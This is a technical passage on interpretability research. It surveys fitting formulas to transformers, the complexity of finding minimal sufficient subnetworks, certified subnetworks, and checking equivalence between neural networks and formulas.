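Researchers can also use a formula to test whether a network has learned a known law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planetary orbits in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to output the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and used PySR to fit a formula to its outputs in terms of the two masses and the distance r.

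They did this five times with different samples of 1,000 points and got five different laws. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on the distance, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). None resembled Newton's m₁m₂/r². As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts the force from the two most similar known cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions all five times, so the search could find the law when the predictions reflected it.

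The control had an advantage because it received the masses. The transformer received only positions, and a light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's mass. The transformer therefore had to learn the scale of the force for each solar system from two force values in its training data. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from their orbits. The law fitted to that transformer was m₁/eʳ, which correctly weakens with distance but is still wrong.

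All five samples came from one transformer with one set of weights, which computes a single function, though Vafa and colleagues write that it behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The five conflicting formulas cannot all describe that function exactly, and probably none does. They are evidence that the network's output isn't Newton's law, but they don't identify the function. The output may depend on something other than the two masses and the distance, in which case no search over those variables could find an exact formula for it.

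In a later study, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suggest what the right variables might be. They attribute the failure partly to the way Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, which obscured which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could see. With two positions, a linear formula could recover the force from the network's internal activations with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse could be recovered with an R² of about 0.998.

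The networks with the longer context also predicted the orbits more accurately. They had apparently learned something like Kepler's geometry, which is enough to predict the orbits when every planet moves on an ellipse. A search for a formula in terms of the ellipse might succeed where a search for a force law fails, but Liu and colleagues did not attempt one. They note that their method requires knowing which quantity to look for, and that it can show that the quantity is present in the network but not which equation the network uses.

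### Programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to write a Python function for each attention head in four transformers. They gave the model examples of which tokens the head attended to, and asked for a function that predicts this from the text alone. They scored each function by comparing its weight for each token with the head's real weight, and dividing the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens the weights 0.7 and 0.3 and the function gives them 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%.

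For Llama-3B, the best program for each head had an average overlap of 79%. In 96% of cases in GPT-2, the best program for a head had been written for a different head. This suggests that many programs capture common patterns, such as attending to the first token, rather than anything specific to one head.

Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, and up to 30 to 40% could be replaced without a significant loss on multiple-choice tests. Hayes and colleagues infer that the programs capture the role of these heads almost completely, but their own control weakens that claim. Deleting the heads gave nearly the same test results until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The perplexity results are better evidence that the programs capture something the models use, because programs did better than deletion at every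 level in GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

Even a perfect program of this kind would describe only part of a head. It predicts the weights αₜₛ, which determine how much the head attends to each position, but it does not replace the matrix M, which determines what the head passes on. The real head also computes its weights from the residual stream, whereas the program uses the original text. Changing the vectors in an earlier layer could therefore change the head's attention without changing the program's output.

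### When a replacement is also an explanation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related objection to replacement network layers trained to have readable parts. Researchers treat two mechanisms as equally faithful if they always give the same outputs in tests, even if the readable parts of one match nothing in the original. A stronger test is to change something inside the original model. In one well-known example, a feature for Texas becomes active before a model answers "Austin". When researchers suppress it and activate one for California, the model answers "Sacramento".

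A formula for a Qwen layer would need variables with a known meaning, and it should predict the new output when we change one of them in the original model. It would also have to predict the layer's output clearly better than the average output does, and a new search on different text should lead to the same formula. For arithmetic, it should at least predict which new questions the model will get wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark come closer to this standard, because they modelled the outputs of feed-forward layers and attention heads, as well as the inputs to single neurons' activation functions, and checked their account by intervening on the model.

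Some researchers use structured descriptions instead of numerical formulas for learned features. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes a language with separate terms for exact tokens, forms of a word and categories of meaning, which can be restricted to particular contexts. These descriptions are short and consistent but, like Cammarata's neuron labels, omit the exact size of the activation. Deciding whether a word belongs to a category also requires judgement. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives equations that closely fit the internal representations of several networks. However, a simple program could perform all the tasks it covers perfectly, and the paper notes that this is not true of most tasks involving natural language.

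An exact description of a network can be useful even when the network is wrong. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies transformers whose restricted architecture lets them be translated directly into Python. One of the programs correctly counts seven occurrences of a symbol but gives the wrong answer because seven is not among its answer labels. Unlike the sine term in the multiplication formula, the code shows why the error occurs.

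## Searching for a small subnetwork instead of a formula

The formulas fitted to Qwen's layers were hard to interpret because each variable was a weighted sum of 1,536 numbers. Another approach avoids new variables by searching the network's own neurons, attention heads or other units for a few that are enough to produce a given behaviour. Interpretability researchers call such a selection a circuit, but *subnetwork* avoids confusion with Boolean circuits.

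Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small subnetwork that works is NP-hard, even if it only has to work for a single input. The problem is this hard even though it looks easier than symbolic regression. There are finitely many candidates, all known in advance, with no constants to fit, and at least one always works because the whole network is enough.

### One input or all inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six units:

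| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | always 0 |

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of units are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is always x₂. Removing a unit means setting its value to zero.

A subnetwork is *sufficient*, or faithful, if it gives the same output as the full network. It is *locally* sufficient if this holds for one given input, and *globally* sufficient if it holds for every input. When x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the unit v₄ alone gives the correct output of 1, so it is locally sufficient for that input. It is not globally sufficient, because when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 it still gives 1 but the full network gives 0. The unit v₁ alone is globally sufficient, and so is the pair v₂ and v₄.

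Of the 64 possible subnetworks, 16 are globally sufficient, so finding one does not show that the network depends on those particular units. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which searches for subnetworks in simulations based on maps of animals' neural wiring, warns that sufficient subnetworks are generally not unique. It adds that a subnetwork's being sufficient in the simulation is no evidence that the animal needs it.

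### A reduction from cliques

The local version of the problem is to decide, given a network, an input and a number s, whether some sufficient subnetwork has at most s neurons. This is in NP because running a proposed subnetwork once is enough to check it. Adolfi and colleagues prove it NP-hard by a reduction from the clique problem, another of Karp's 21 NP-complete problems. The clique problem is to decide whether a graph contains k vertices with an edge between every two of them.

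The reduction essentially turns the graph into a network with an input neuron, one neuron for each vertex, one for each edge, and an output neuron. The input neuron sends a 1 to every vertex neuron, which passes it on. An edge neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the outputs of the neurons for the edge's two vertices, so it outputs 1 only if both vertex neurons are present in the subnetwork. A clique of k vertices has k(k − 1)/2 edges, and the output neuron gives 1 if at least that many edge neurons are active. The size limit s is k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2, just enough for the clique's vertex and edge neurons plus the input and output neurons.

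Suppose k = 3 and the graph has vertices A, B, C and D and edges AB, BC, AC and CD. The network has ten neurons and outputs 1, and the subnetwork may have at most eight neurons. Keeping A, B, C, the three edges between them and the two end neurons uses exactly eight, and the output is still 1. If the edge AC is replaced with AD, the graph becomes a square. Any three of its edges touch all four vertices, so a sufficient subnetwork needs at least nine neurons and the answer is "no".

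This network has only two hidden layers, one input and one output, and every weight is 0 or 1, so restricting the problem to shallow networks with simple weights doesn't make it easy. Looking only for very small subnetworks doesn't help enough either. The limit s depends only on k, and the clique problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by k, so the subnetwork problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the subnetwork's size. Trying every choice of ten units from 100,000 would require testing about 2.8 × 10⁴³ subnetworks. Symbolic regression is easier in this respect, but only if the primitive set is fixed.

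### All inputs, and approximate answers

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for global sufficiency, which puts it at the same level of the polynomial hierarchy as the minimum equivalent expression problem. Even checking whether a single neuron is globally sufficient can be hard. For example, a network might output 1 if its input bits satisfy a 3-SAT formula and 0 otherwise. Removing everything except the output neuron makes the network always output 0, so that neuron alone is globally sufficient exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Lee's theorem relies on the same difficulty.

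The problem remains hard even if the subnetwork may be slightly larger than the minimum. If the clique reduction uses ten neurons for each vertex instead of one, and an edge neuron responds only when all 20 neurons for its two vertices are present, the smallest sufficient subnetwork has 35 neurons for the graph with the triangle and 45 for the square. An algorithm that always came within nine neurons of the minimum could still tell the two graphs apart. Using more neurons per vertex rules out any other fixed margin in the same way. Adolfi and colleagues also prove hardness for multiplicative approximation schemes, whose error is a percentage of the minimum, and for probabilistic ones, which may sometimes fail.

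### Quasi-minimal subnetworks

Adolfi and colleagues find that a weaker goal, a *quasi-minimal* subnetwork, is easy to reach. Such a subnetwork is sufficient and contains at least one unit, called a breaking point, whose removal makes it insufficient. Its other units may all be superfluous.

The algorithm puts the units in a list and removes them from the front. The full network passes the test and, apart from trivial cases, the network with every unit removed fails it, so there must be a unit whose removal turns a pass into a fail. Binary search finds such a unit by testing the middle of the remaining range and keeping the half that begins with a pass and ends with a fail. For a million units, this takes at most 20 tests. If the test concerns only one input, each test is a single run of the network and the whole search takes polynomial time, but if it concerns all inputs, each test is again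 a coNP question.

For the toy network, suppose the list runs from v₆ down to v₁, and each test checks all four inputs. The first test removes v₆, v₅ and v₄. The remaining units still give x₂, so the network passes. The second test also removes v₃. The remaining units, v₁ and v₂, give the wrong output whenever x₁ = 1, so the algorithm stops and returns v₁, v₂ and v₃, with v₃ as the breaking point.

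In the opposite order, the first test removes v₁, v₂ and v₃ and fails. The second removes only v₁ and also fails. The algorithm then returns all six units, although v₁ alone would have been enough. The result satisfies the definition but doesn't simplify the network.

Hadad and colleagues distinguish three stronger requirements:

| Requirement | What makes the subnetwork insufficient | Example in the toy network |
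|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular unit | All six units |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit | v₁, v₂ and v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | Removing any group, and no other sufficient subnetwork is smaller | v₁ |

They give v₁ to v₅ as an example of a subnetwork that is only quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five units changes the output. Local minimality is therefore also a weak guarantee, since v₂, v₃, v₄ and v₅ can be removed together without changing the output.

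A breaking point is still useful to someone who wants to intervene, because it identifies a unit that the subnetwork's output depends on. But the full network may contain a backup for that unit, in which case removing the unit from the full network would not change the output.

### Subnetworks with proved guarantees

Most methods for finding subnetworks test them on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a subnetwork's output stays close to the full network's throughout a region of inputs. The region contains every image made by changing each pixel of a given image by at most a small amount ε. They feed the same input to the network and a copy of it in which the removed units are fixed at zero. They then use α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier, to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance within the region.

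The search starts with the full network and considers each unit once, from the last layer to the first. It removes the unit if the verifier proves that the remaining subnetwork is still close enough. If the verifier runs out of time, the unit stays. Hadad and colleagues compared this with a search that used ordinary tests on sample images instead of the verifier. Each search dealt with three images at a time, and in the three classification tasks those images all showed the same kind of object. The units were neurons in the network for handwritten digits and convolutional filters in the other networks. A filter applies one small set of weights at every position in an image.

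| Task | Units in the network | Units kept, tested on samples | Share that hold throughout the region | Units kept, with proof | Average time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

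The sample-based searches took less than a third of a second on average, but most of the subnetworks they found failed somewhere very close to the images used to find them. The certified subnetworks hold throughout the region by construction, and they needed only about one to three more units on average.

These guarantees cover very small regions. For the digits, ε was 0.01, and raising it to 0.05 increased the average subnetwork from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons and the time from 10 to 28 minutes. For the runway images, raising ε from 0.005 to 0.01 left 7.9 of the eight filters in place. A subnetwork that had to work for every image might therefore be almost the whole network.

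The results also depend on how much error the user accepts. In the digit experiment, the network's score for the correct digit could change by up to 2. With a limit of 0.5, the subnetworks averaged 22 neurons, and with a limit of 3 they averaged 12.3. None of these subnetworks describes the network exactly, even within its region, because the proof allows this error.

Setting the removed units to zero is also somewhat arbitrary, since a unit may never be zero on real images. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee, which covers running the subnetwork on the original image while the removed units take any values they would have on some nearby image. For the photographs, with a much stricter tolerance of 0.1, the certified subnetworks kept 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes to find. For the digits, the certified subnetworks had 17 neurons on average, compared with 20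 when the search set removed units to zero and tested only on samples. Only 58% of those larger subnetworks held throughout the region.

### How close the search comes to the minimum

A single pass through the units can stop far from the minimum, because adding a unit to a sufficient subnetwork can make it insufficient. In the toy network, v₁ is sufficient on its own but not together with v₂. If adding units never makes a sufficient subnetwork insufficient, one pass always ends with a subset-minimal subnetwork.

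Hadad and colleagues prove that their two guarantees together ensure this under two conditions. The values allowed for removed units must include all those that can occur in the input region, and any values that different units can take separately must also be able to occur together. Trained networks may easily violate the second condition. For example, two neurons with the same weights can never take different values at once. Hadad and colleagues do not report testing whether their networks meet this condition.

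If adding units never breaks sufficiency, one can also find a lower limit on the size of the smallest sufficient subnetwork. Suppose removing unit a from the full network makes it insufficient, and so does removing b and c together. Every sufficient subnetwork must then contain a and at least one of b and c, so it has at least two units. Hadad and colleagues call groups such as {a} and {b, c} blocking sets. The smallest set of units that includes a member of every blocking set is the smallest sufficient subnetwork. Finding this set is NP-complete, but modern solvers often find it quickly.

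The blocking sets take longer to find. A network with 34 neurons has 6,579 groups of up to three neurons, and the verifier may take up to 30 seconds to check one. Hadad and colleagues searched for such groups with 14 parallel processes, for 50 images of digits. Because they left out larger blocking sets, the selection was sometimes too small to be sufficient, and its size was then only a lower limit on the size of a sufficient subnetwork. In some runs, the single pass found a subnetwork whose size equaled this limit, so no smaller one exists, provided the second condition holds. The binary search for a quasi-minimal subnetwork was fastest but kept more units. For one image, the procedure returned an empty subnetwork, because every unit could be removed under the chosen tolerance and region.

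For these small trained networks, a simple search often came close to the best answer, and most of the running time went into proving that each step was safe. The digit search took about 18 seconds per neuron. At that rate, one pass through a million neurons would take about seven months, and proofs for larger networks are generally much slower. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) finds the same limit for proof-based methods in general and notes that a certificate for one subnetwork does not rule out other correct ones.

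Other kinds of guarantees are possible for larger models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) runs a search on up to 1,000 randomly reduced versions of a dataset and certifies that the resulting subnetwork would stay the same under limited changes to the data. Because the method reuses earlier computations, it takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search. On GPT-2, it found subnetworks up to 80% smaller than those of other methods, with equal or better accuracy. The certificate does not guarantee that the subnetwork agrees with the model on inputs outside the data.

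### Do these worst cases matter for transformers?

Adolfi and colleagues prove their theorems for multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of feed-forward layers without attention, and for the worst possible weights. One could object that neither assumption fits a trained transformer well.

The difference in architecture is the less serious problem. Adolfi and colleagues chose perceptrons as a first step partly because transformers contain feed-forward layers. If all the attention heads in a transformer output zero, only these layers remain, and they can carry out the computation in the clique reduction. An algorithm that found the smallest sufficient set of neurons in every transformer would therefore solve the clique problem.

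Some hardness results do not carry over so easily. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) points out that Boolean circuits with threshold gates can simulate certain transformers, but that this does not mean transformers can compute everything such circuits can. It therefore gives a direct proof, for a class of transformers, that a different task, certifying a model from examples, is hard.

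The objection about worst-case weights is harder to answer, because networks aren't trained to encode clique problems. Adolfi and colleagues respond by using parameterized complexity to test whether restricting features such as depth, the number of inputs and outputs, the size of the weights and the size of the subnetwork makes the problem easier. They find that many versions stay hard even when several of these are small. Relaxing the goal to quasi-minimality helps, but the approximation schemes they study do not. They also show that some of the hard problems can be translated into others with well-understood heuristics.

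This reply implies that if a method reliably finds the smallest subnetworks in trained transformers, the reason can't just be that the networks are shallow or the subnetworks small. The trained weights must have some further property that helps the search, and whether they do is an empirical dispute that the theorems leave open. The results for the digit network are mildly encouraging, but they come from 34 neurons, few enough that a computer could list all 17 billion subnetworks.

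### Units or formulas

Keeping the original units lets a researcher change any unit of the subnetwork in the model itself and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. This may not be possible with a fitted formula, which can produce the same outputs through steps that the network doesn't perform.

But searching for a subnetwork can only remove parts of a network, not change the weights that remain, which limits how much it can simplify. Suppose a network adds up 1,000 identical neurons, each contributing ReLU(x)/1000. The total is ReLU(x), but removing any neuron changes it, so the smallest exact subnetwork is the whole network. In the problem that Lee studies, the replacement may have new weights, so a single neuron is enough, and the equivalent formula has two nodes.

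Even a subnetwork with few units can be impossible to read. The certified subnetworks for digits keep about 16 neurons, but a neuron in the first layer takes in 784 pixels, and its formula alone has 3,138 nodes. Hadad and colleagues had to examine a subnetwork's units separately to get an idea of what they do. In one example, the proof required a filter that the search on samples had left out. In heatmaps for a picture of a bird, this was the only filter kept in the first layer that responded positively to the area below the bird, where much of the change to the image was concentrated. Hadad and colleagues present this only as a possible explanation for why the proof required the filter.

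In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that subnetworks of neurons are dense and hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. They prefer the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large collection. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Using these features gives up part of the advantage of searching for a subnetwork, because they are not the model's own units and the autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately.

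There are also far more features than neurons, so testing each one by removing it takes too much computation. Yin and colleagues record the activations once and use linear regression, with a penalty on the number and size of connections, to find which features predict which later ones. On a benchmark with known answers, the method matched the accuracy of leading methods that estimate the effects of interventions, with a fraction of the computation. They also applied it to models with up to nine billion parameters. But the method finds statistical dependencies and does not test whether the selected features are sufficient. They note that methods that directly optimize faithfulness offer guarantees that theirs does not.

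Subnetworks and formulas can also be used together. The subnetwork shows where a computation takes place, and a formula or program states what it computes. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to decide whether an extracted subnetwork makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated domain. If it does not, the solver can return an input on which the two disagree. The solver can take small subnetworks directly. When attempts to find suitable subnetworks in trained models failed, the paper changed the models instead. It installed a known program as the attention mechanism and adjusted only parameters that have no effect once the program is removed.

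## Checking that a formula and a network agree on every input

Finding a formula for a network does not prove that the two agree on every input. A single input on which their outputs differ disproves equality, but matching outputs prove it only if the tests cover the whole domain or a further argument covers the untested inputs.

### Eleven image blocks or fifteen

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows how much the untried inputs can matter, using a decision tree rather than a neural network to classify handwritten digits. Simas divided each image into sixteen blocks and reduced each block to one of four brightness levels. After training the tree, Simas left it unchanged and asked how many blocks someone has to know to recover its prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

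The held-out images gave 510 distinct inputs. On these, eleven blocks are enough to determine the tree's prediction, because inputs that agree on those blocks always get the same prediction. Simas tried all 65,536 sets of blocks and found no smaller set that works. But if the tree may receive any combination of levels, fifteen blocks are needed. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that differ only in that block and get different predictions.

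The test data could not reveal this because 510 inputs are only about one in 8.4 million of the 4.3 billion combinations. Larger random samples give only a limited guarantee. If a formula matches a network on 3,000 inputs drawn at random from the domain, one can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 0.1% of the domain. For Simas's domain, that is still 4.3 million inputs, and the guarantee fails if the inputs later come from a different source. Many of the 4.3 billion combinations look nothing like handwriting, so a program that only receives digits may need fewer than fifteen blocks, and any claim of equality has to state the domain it covers.

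Simas could compare the tree's 121 leaves instead of doing 4.3 billion runs. Each leaf gives one prediction for a box of inputs, defined by a range of levels for every block. Dropping some blocks is unsafe exactly when two leaves with different predictions have boxes that overlap on all the remaining blocks. There are at most 7,260 pairs of leaves to compare.

Simas proves that deciding whether even one input of an arbitrary Boolean circuit is superfluous is coNP-complete. The proof takes a propositional formula φ and adds one input bit. The circuit outputs "true" when the bit is 0 and the value of φ when it is 1. The extra bit is superfluous exactly when φ is true for every assignment.

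### Checking a component with two neurons

A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions where it behaves simply, but nobody has a list of them in advance. Suppose a component computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and someone proposes the formula min(max(x, 0), 1), which limits x to the range from 0 to 1. Each neuron is either off or on, which gives four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs | Component | Formula |
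|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | x |
| on | on | x ≥ 1 | x − (x − 1) = 1 | 1 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The last case is impossible because it requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1. In each of the others, the component is a linear function and the conditions on x are linear inequalities. A solver can therefore use linear programming, which takes polynomial time, to find the largest and smallest difference between the component and the formula. Both differences are zero in every case, so the component and the formula are equal for all real numbers.

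A search using only inputs between 0 and 1 might have proposed the formula x instead. The solver would find no difference in the second case, but in the third it would return a counterexample such as x = 2, where the component gives 1 and the formula gives 2.

This proof assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, when x = 100,000,000, x − 1 rounds back to x, so the component outputs 0 instead of 1. A proof about the program that runs has to restrict the domain or account for rounding.

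### How the regions multiply

Without ReLUs, a single linear program would be enough to check agreement, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, though many never occur. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and six neurons in two layers. Only seven of its 64 possible patterns occur, and the function it computes, max(−y, min(0, −x)), has three linear pieces.

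The maximum number of regions depends heavily on the number of inputs. A single layer of 100 neurons with two inputs produces at most 5,051 regions, since each neuron draws one line across the plane. With 100 inputs, the same layer can produce 2¹⁰⁰ regions, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. Stargalla and colleagues prove that even counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

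Exact equality between two networks with one hidden layer is nevertheless easy to check without listing the regions. The networks are equal if their difference, which is also a network with one hidden layer, is zero everywhere. Each neuron in this difference network bends the function along a hyperplane (a point for one input, a line for two). Neurons that bend it along different hyperplanes cannot cancel each other. The check therefore only has to group the neurons that share a hyperplane, confirm that the bends in each group add up to zero, and confirm that the remaining linear function is zero. For example, ReLU(2x − 2) and −2·ReLU(x − 1) both bend at x = 1, and their changes of slope, 2 and −2, cancel.

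Stargalla and colleagues prove that checking equality is coNP-complete for networks with two or more hidden layers. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) explains the hardness with a construction by Froese and colleagues, which turns a graph whose vertices have k colours into a network f with one hidden layer. If the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, the maximum of f is k + k(k − 1)/2, and otherwise it is at least 1 lower. For three colours, the maximum is either 6 or at most 5. Adding one more neuron gives ReLU(f(x) − 5), which is zero everywhere exactly when the graph has no such clique. Proving that a network equals a formula is therefore as hard as ruling out such a clique, even when the formula is just 0.

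The same paper gives a polynomial-time test for networks with two hidden layers, but only if the architecture has a bottleneck and the weights are generic, meaning they avoid certain coincidences. Dropping either condition makes the problem coNP-hard again.

If a formula and a network disagree on some input, there is always a short proof, which is a list of which neurons are on. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that fixing this list turns the remaining problem into a linear program, which can be solved to find a suitable input. Confirming that the formula is right is difficult because there may be exponentially many lists to rule out.

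### Allowing a tolerance

The constants in a fitted formula rarely match a network exactly, so it is more practical to check whether the two stay within some tolerance ε of each other on a bounded domain. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this problem is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Comparing only decisions is also hard, since finding an input for which two classifiers choose different classes is NP-complete, according to *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024).

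Allowing a tolerance can make the check harder. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is NP-complete. If a network's outputs on some box of inputs lie between −10 and 10, they stay within 5 of the constant −5 exactly when none of them is positive. Checking approximate equality with a constant is therefore coNP-hard for such networks, although checking exact equality takes polynomial time.

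In practice, a small domain makes checking much easier because many neurons stay on or off throughout it. If x is between 0.2 and 0.8 in the two-neuron example, only one of the four cases remains. Modern verifiers use branch and bound, as exact symbolic regression does. If the bounds they compute for the output are too wide to prove the claim, they split the domain or handle the cases where a neuron is on and off separately.

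### Formulas with sines or exponentials

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, so a sine formula cannot equal it exactly over an interval and can only agree with it within a tolerance. Many language models use smooth activation functions that contain exponentials, so an exact formula for one of their neurons may need exponentials too. Fixing each neuron as on or off gives a linear program for a ReLU network, but not for these models.

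For formulas with sines and exponentials, checking exact equality can be undecidable, not just coNP-hard. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary expression is zero for all real x, if expressions may combine x, rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, multiplication, absolute values, sines and exponentials. An identity such as sin²x + cos²x = 1 may still settle particular cases easily.

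The problem becomes manageable again if the formula only has to match the network within a tolerance on a bounded domain. Suppose a component outputs x for inputs between 0 and 0.5, and we want to verify that sin x stays within 0.03 of it. Comparing the ranges of x and sin x over the whole interval shows only that they differ by at most 0.5, because it ignores that both depend on the same input and so allows x to be 0.5 while sin x is 0. Splitting the interval into 50 equal pieces and comparing the ranges within each piece brings this bound below 0.03, but the same grid in ten dimensions would have almost 10¹⁷ boxes.

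Enclosing the curve between two straight lines works better. On this interval, sin x lies between 0.9588x and x, so the difference is at most 0.0412 × 0.5 = 0.0206, and the claim holds without any splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses such linear bounds for trigonometric functions, sigmoids and other smooth functions. The lines always leave a small gap around a curve, so this method can prove closeness but not exact equality.

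### How large a network verifiers can handle

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the problems on which the leading tools compete. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner was α,β-CROWN, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Some of the benchmarks were:

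| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Claim to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 203,000 | 4 | The output stays within a margin of a linear formula |
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | Predictions violate physical constraints only slightly |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The class stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
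| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The class stays the same if selected pixels change |

The taxiing benchmark comes closest to checking a formula. Its designers had approximated a controller with a set of linear formulas, each covering one region of the inputs, and wanted to know whether the controller stayed within the stated margins. The power-grid networks include sines and cosines.

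These are the sizes of the networks the organizers set as problems, whether or not the tools could verify them. They also exaggerate what verifiers can do, because some of the claims about the network with 138 million parameters allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced the usual normalization steps to make verification easier. The number of inputs that can vary, and how much they can vary, is often a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters.

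Language models are still too large to verify as a whole. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, but only one layer at a time and only for inputs close to given sentences.

### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

General verifiers don't use what people have learned about how a particular network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge can shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences, so the proofs could not aim for exact equality with the maximum on every input and instead gave a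 lower limit on the share of inputs for which the network is right.

The networks had learned a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues turned different amounts of this explanation into 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
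|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder limits on two parts of the network | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The cubic strategy considers only sequences made from at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that the network is right for a given sequence if it is right for every sequence of this kind that uses only that sequence's numbers and has the same largest and last numbers. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. Moving to the sub-cubic strategy cuts the work by only another factor of 16 and lowers the proved accuracy by 25 points.

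The short proofs guarantee so much less because they use the worst case for anything they don't compute. For example, suppose two parts of a network contribute 10 and 0 for one input, and 0 and 10 for another. The total is 10 both times, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 0. Gross and colleagues narrowed this gap by moving whatever the two parts have in common into one of them before taking the minimum. Without that step, the sub-cubic strategy proves an accuracy of 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

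A more basic problem was bounding small errors. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, each close to a much simpler matrix. Simplifying all four and assuming that the errors combine as badly as possible gives a bound orders of magnitude above the real error, so the proof guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that the small size of such errors often has no short explanation. If so, a formula could approximate a large network very well even if no short proof shows that it does.

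*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer that combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The program uses the explanation to build an idealized network, calculates how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the others in that network, and calculates a limit on how far the real network can deviate from it. Wherever the lead exceeds the possible deviation, the real network must be right. The program ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee, though both had seemed convincing.

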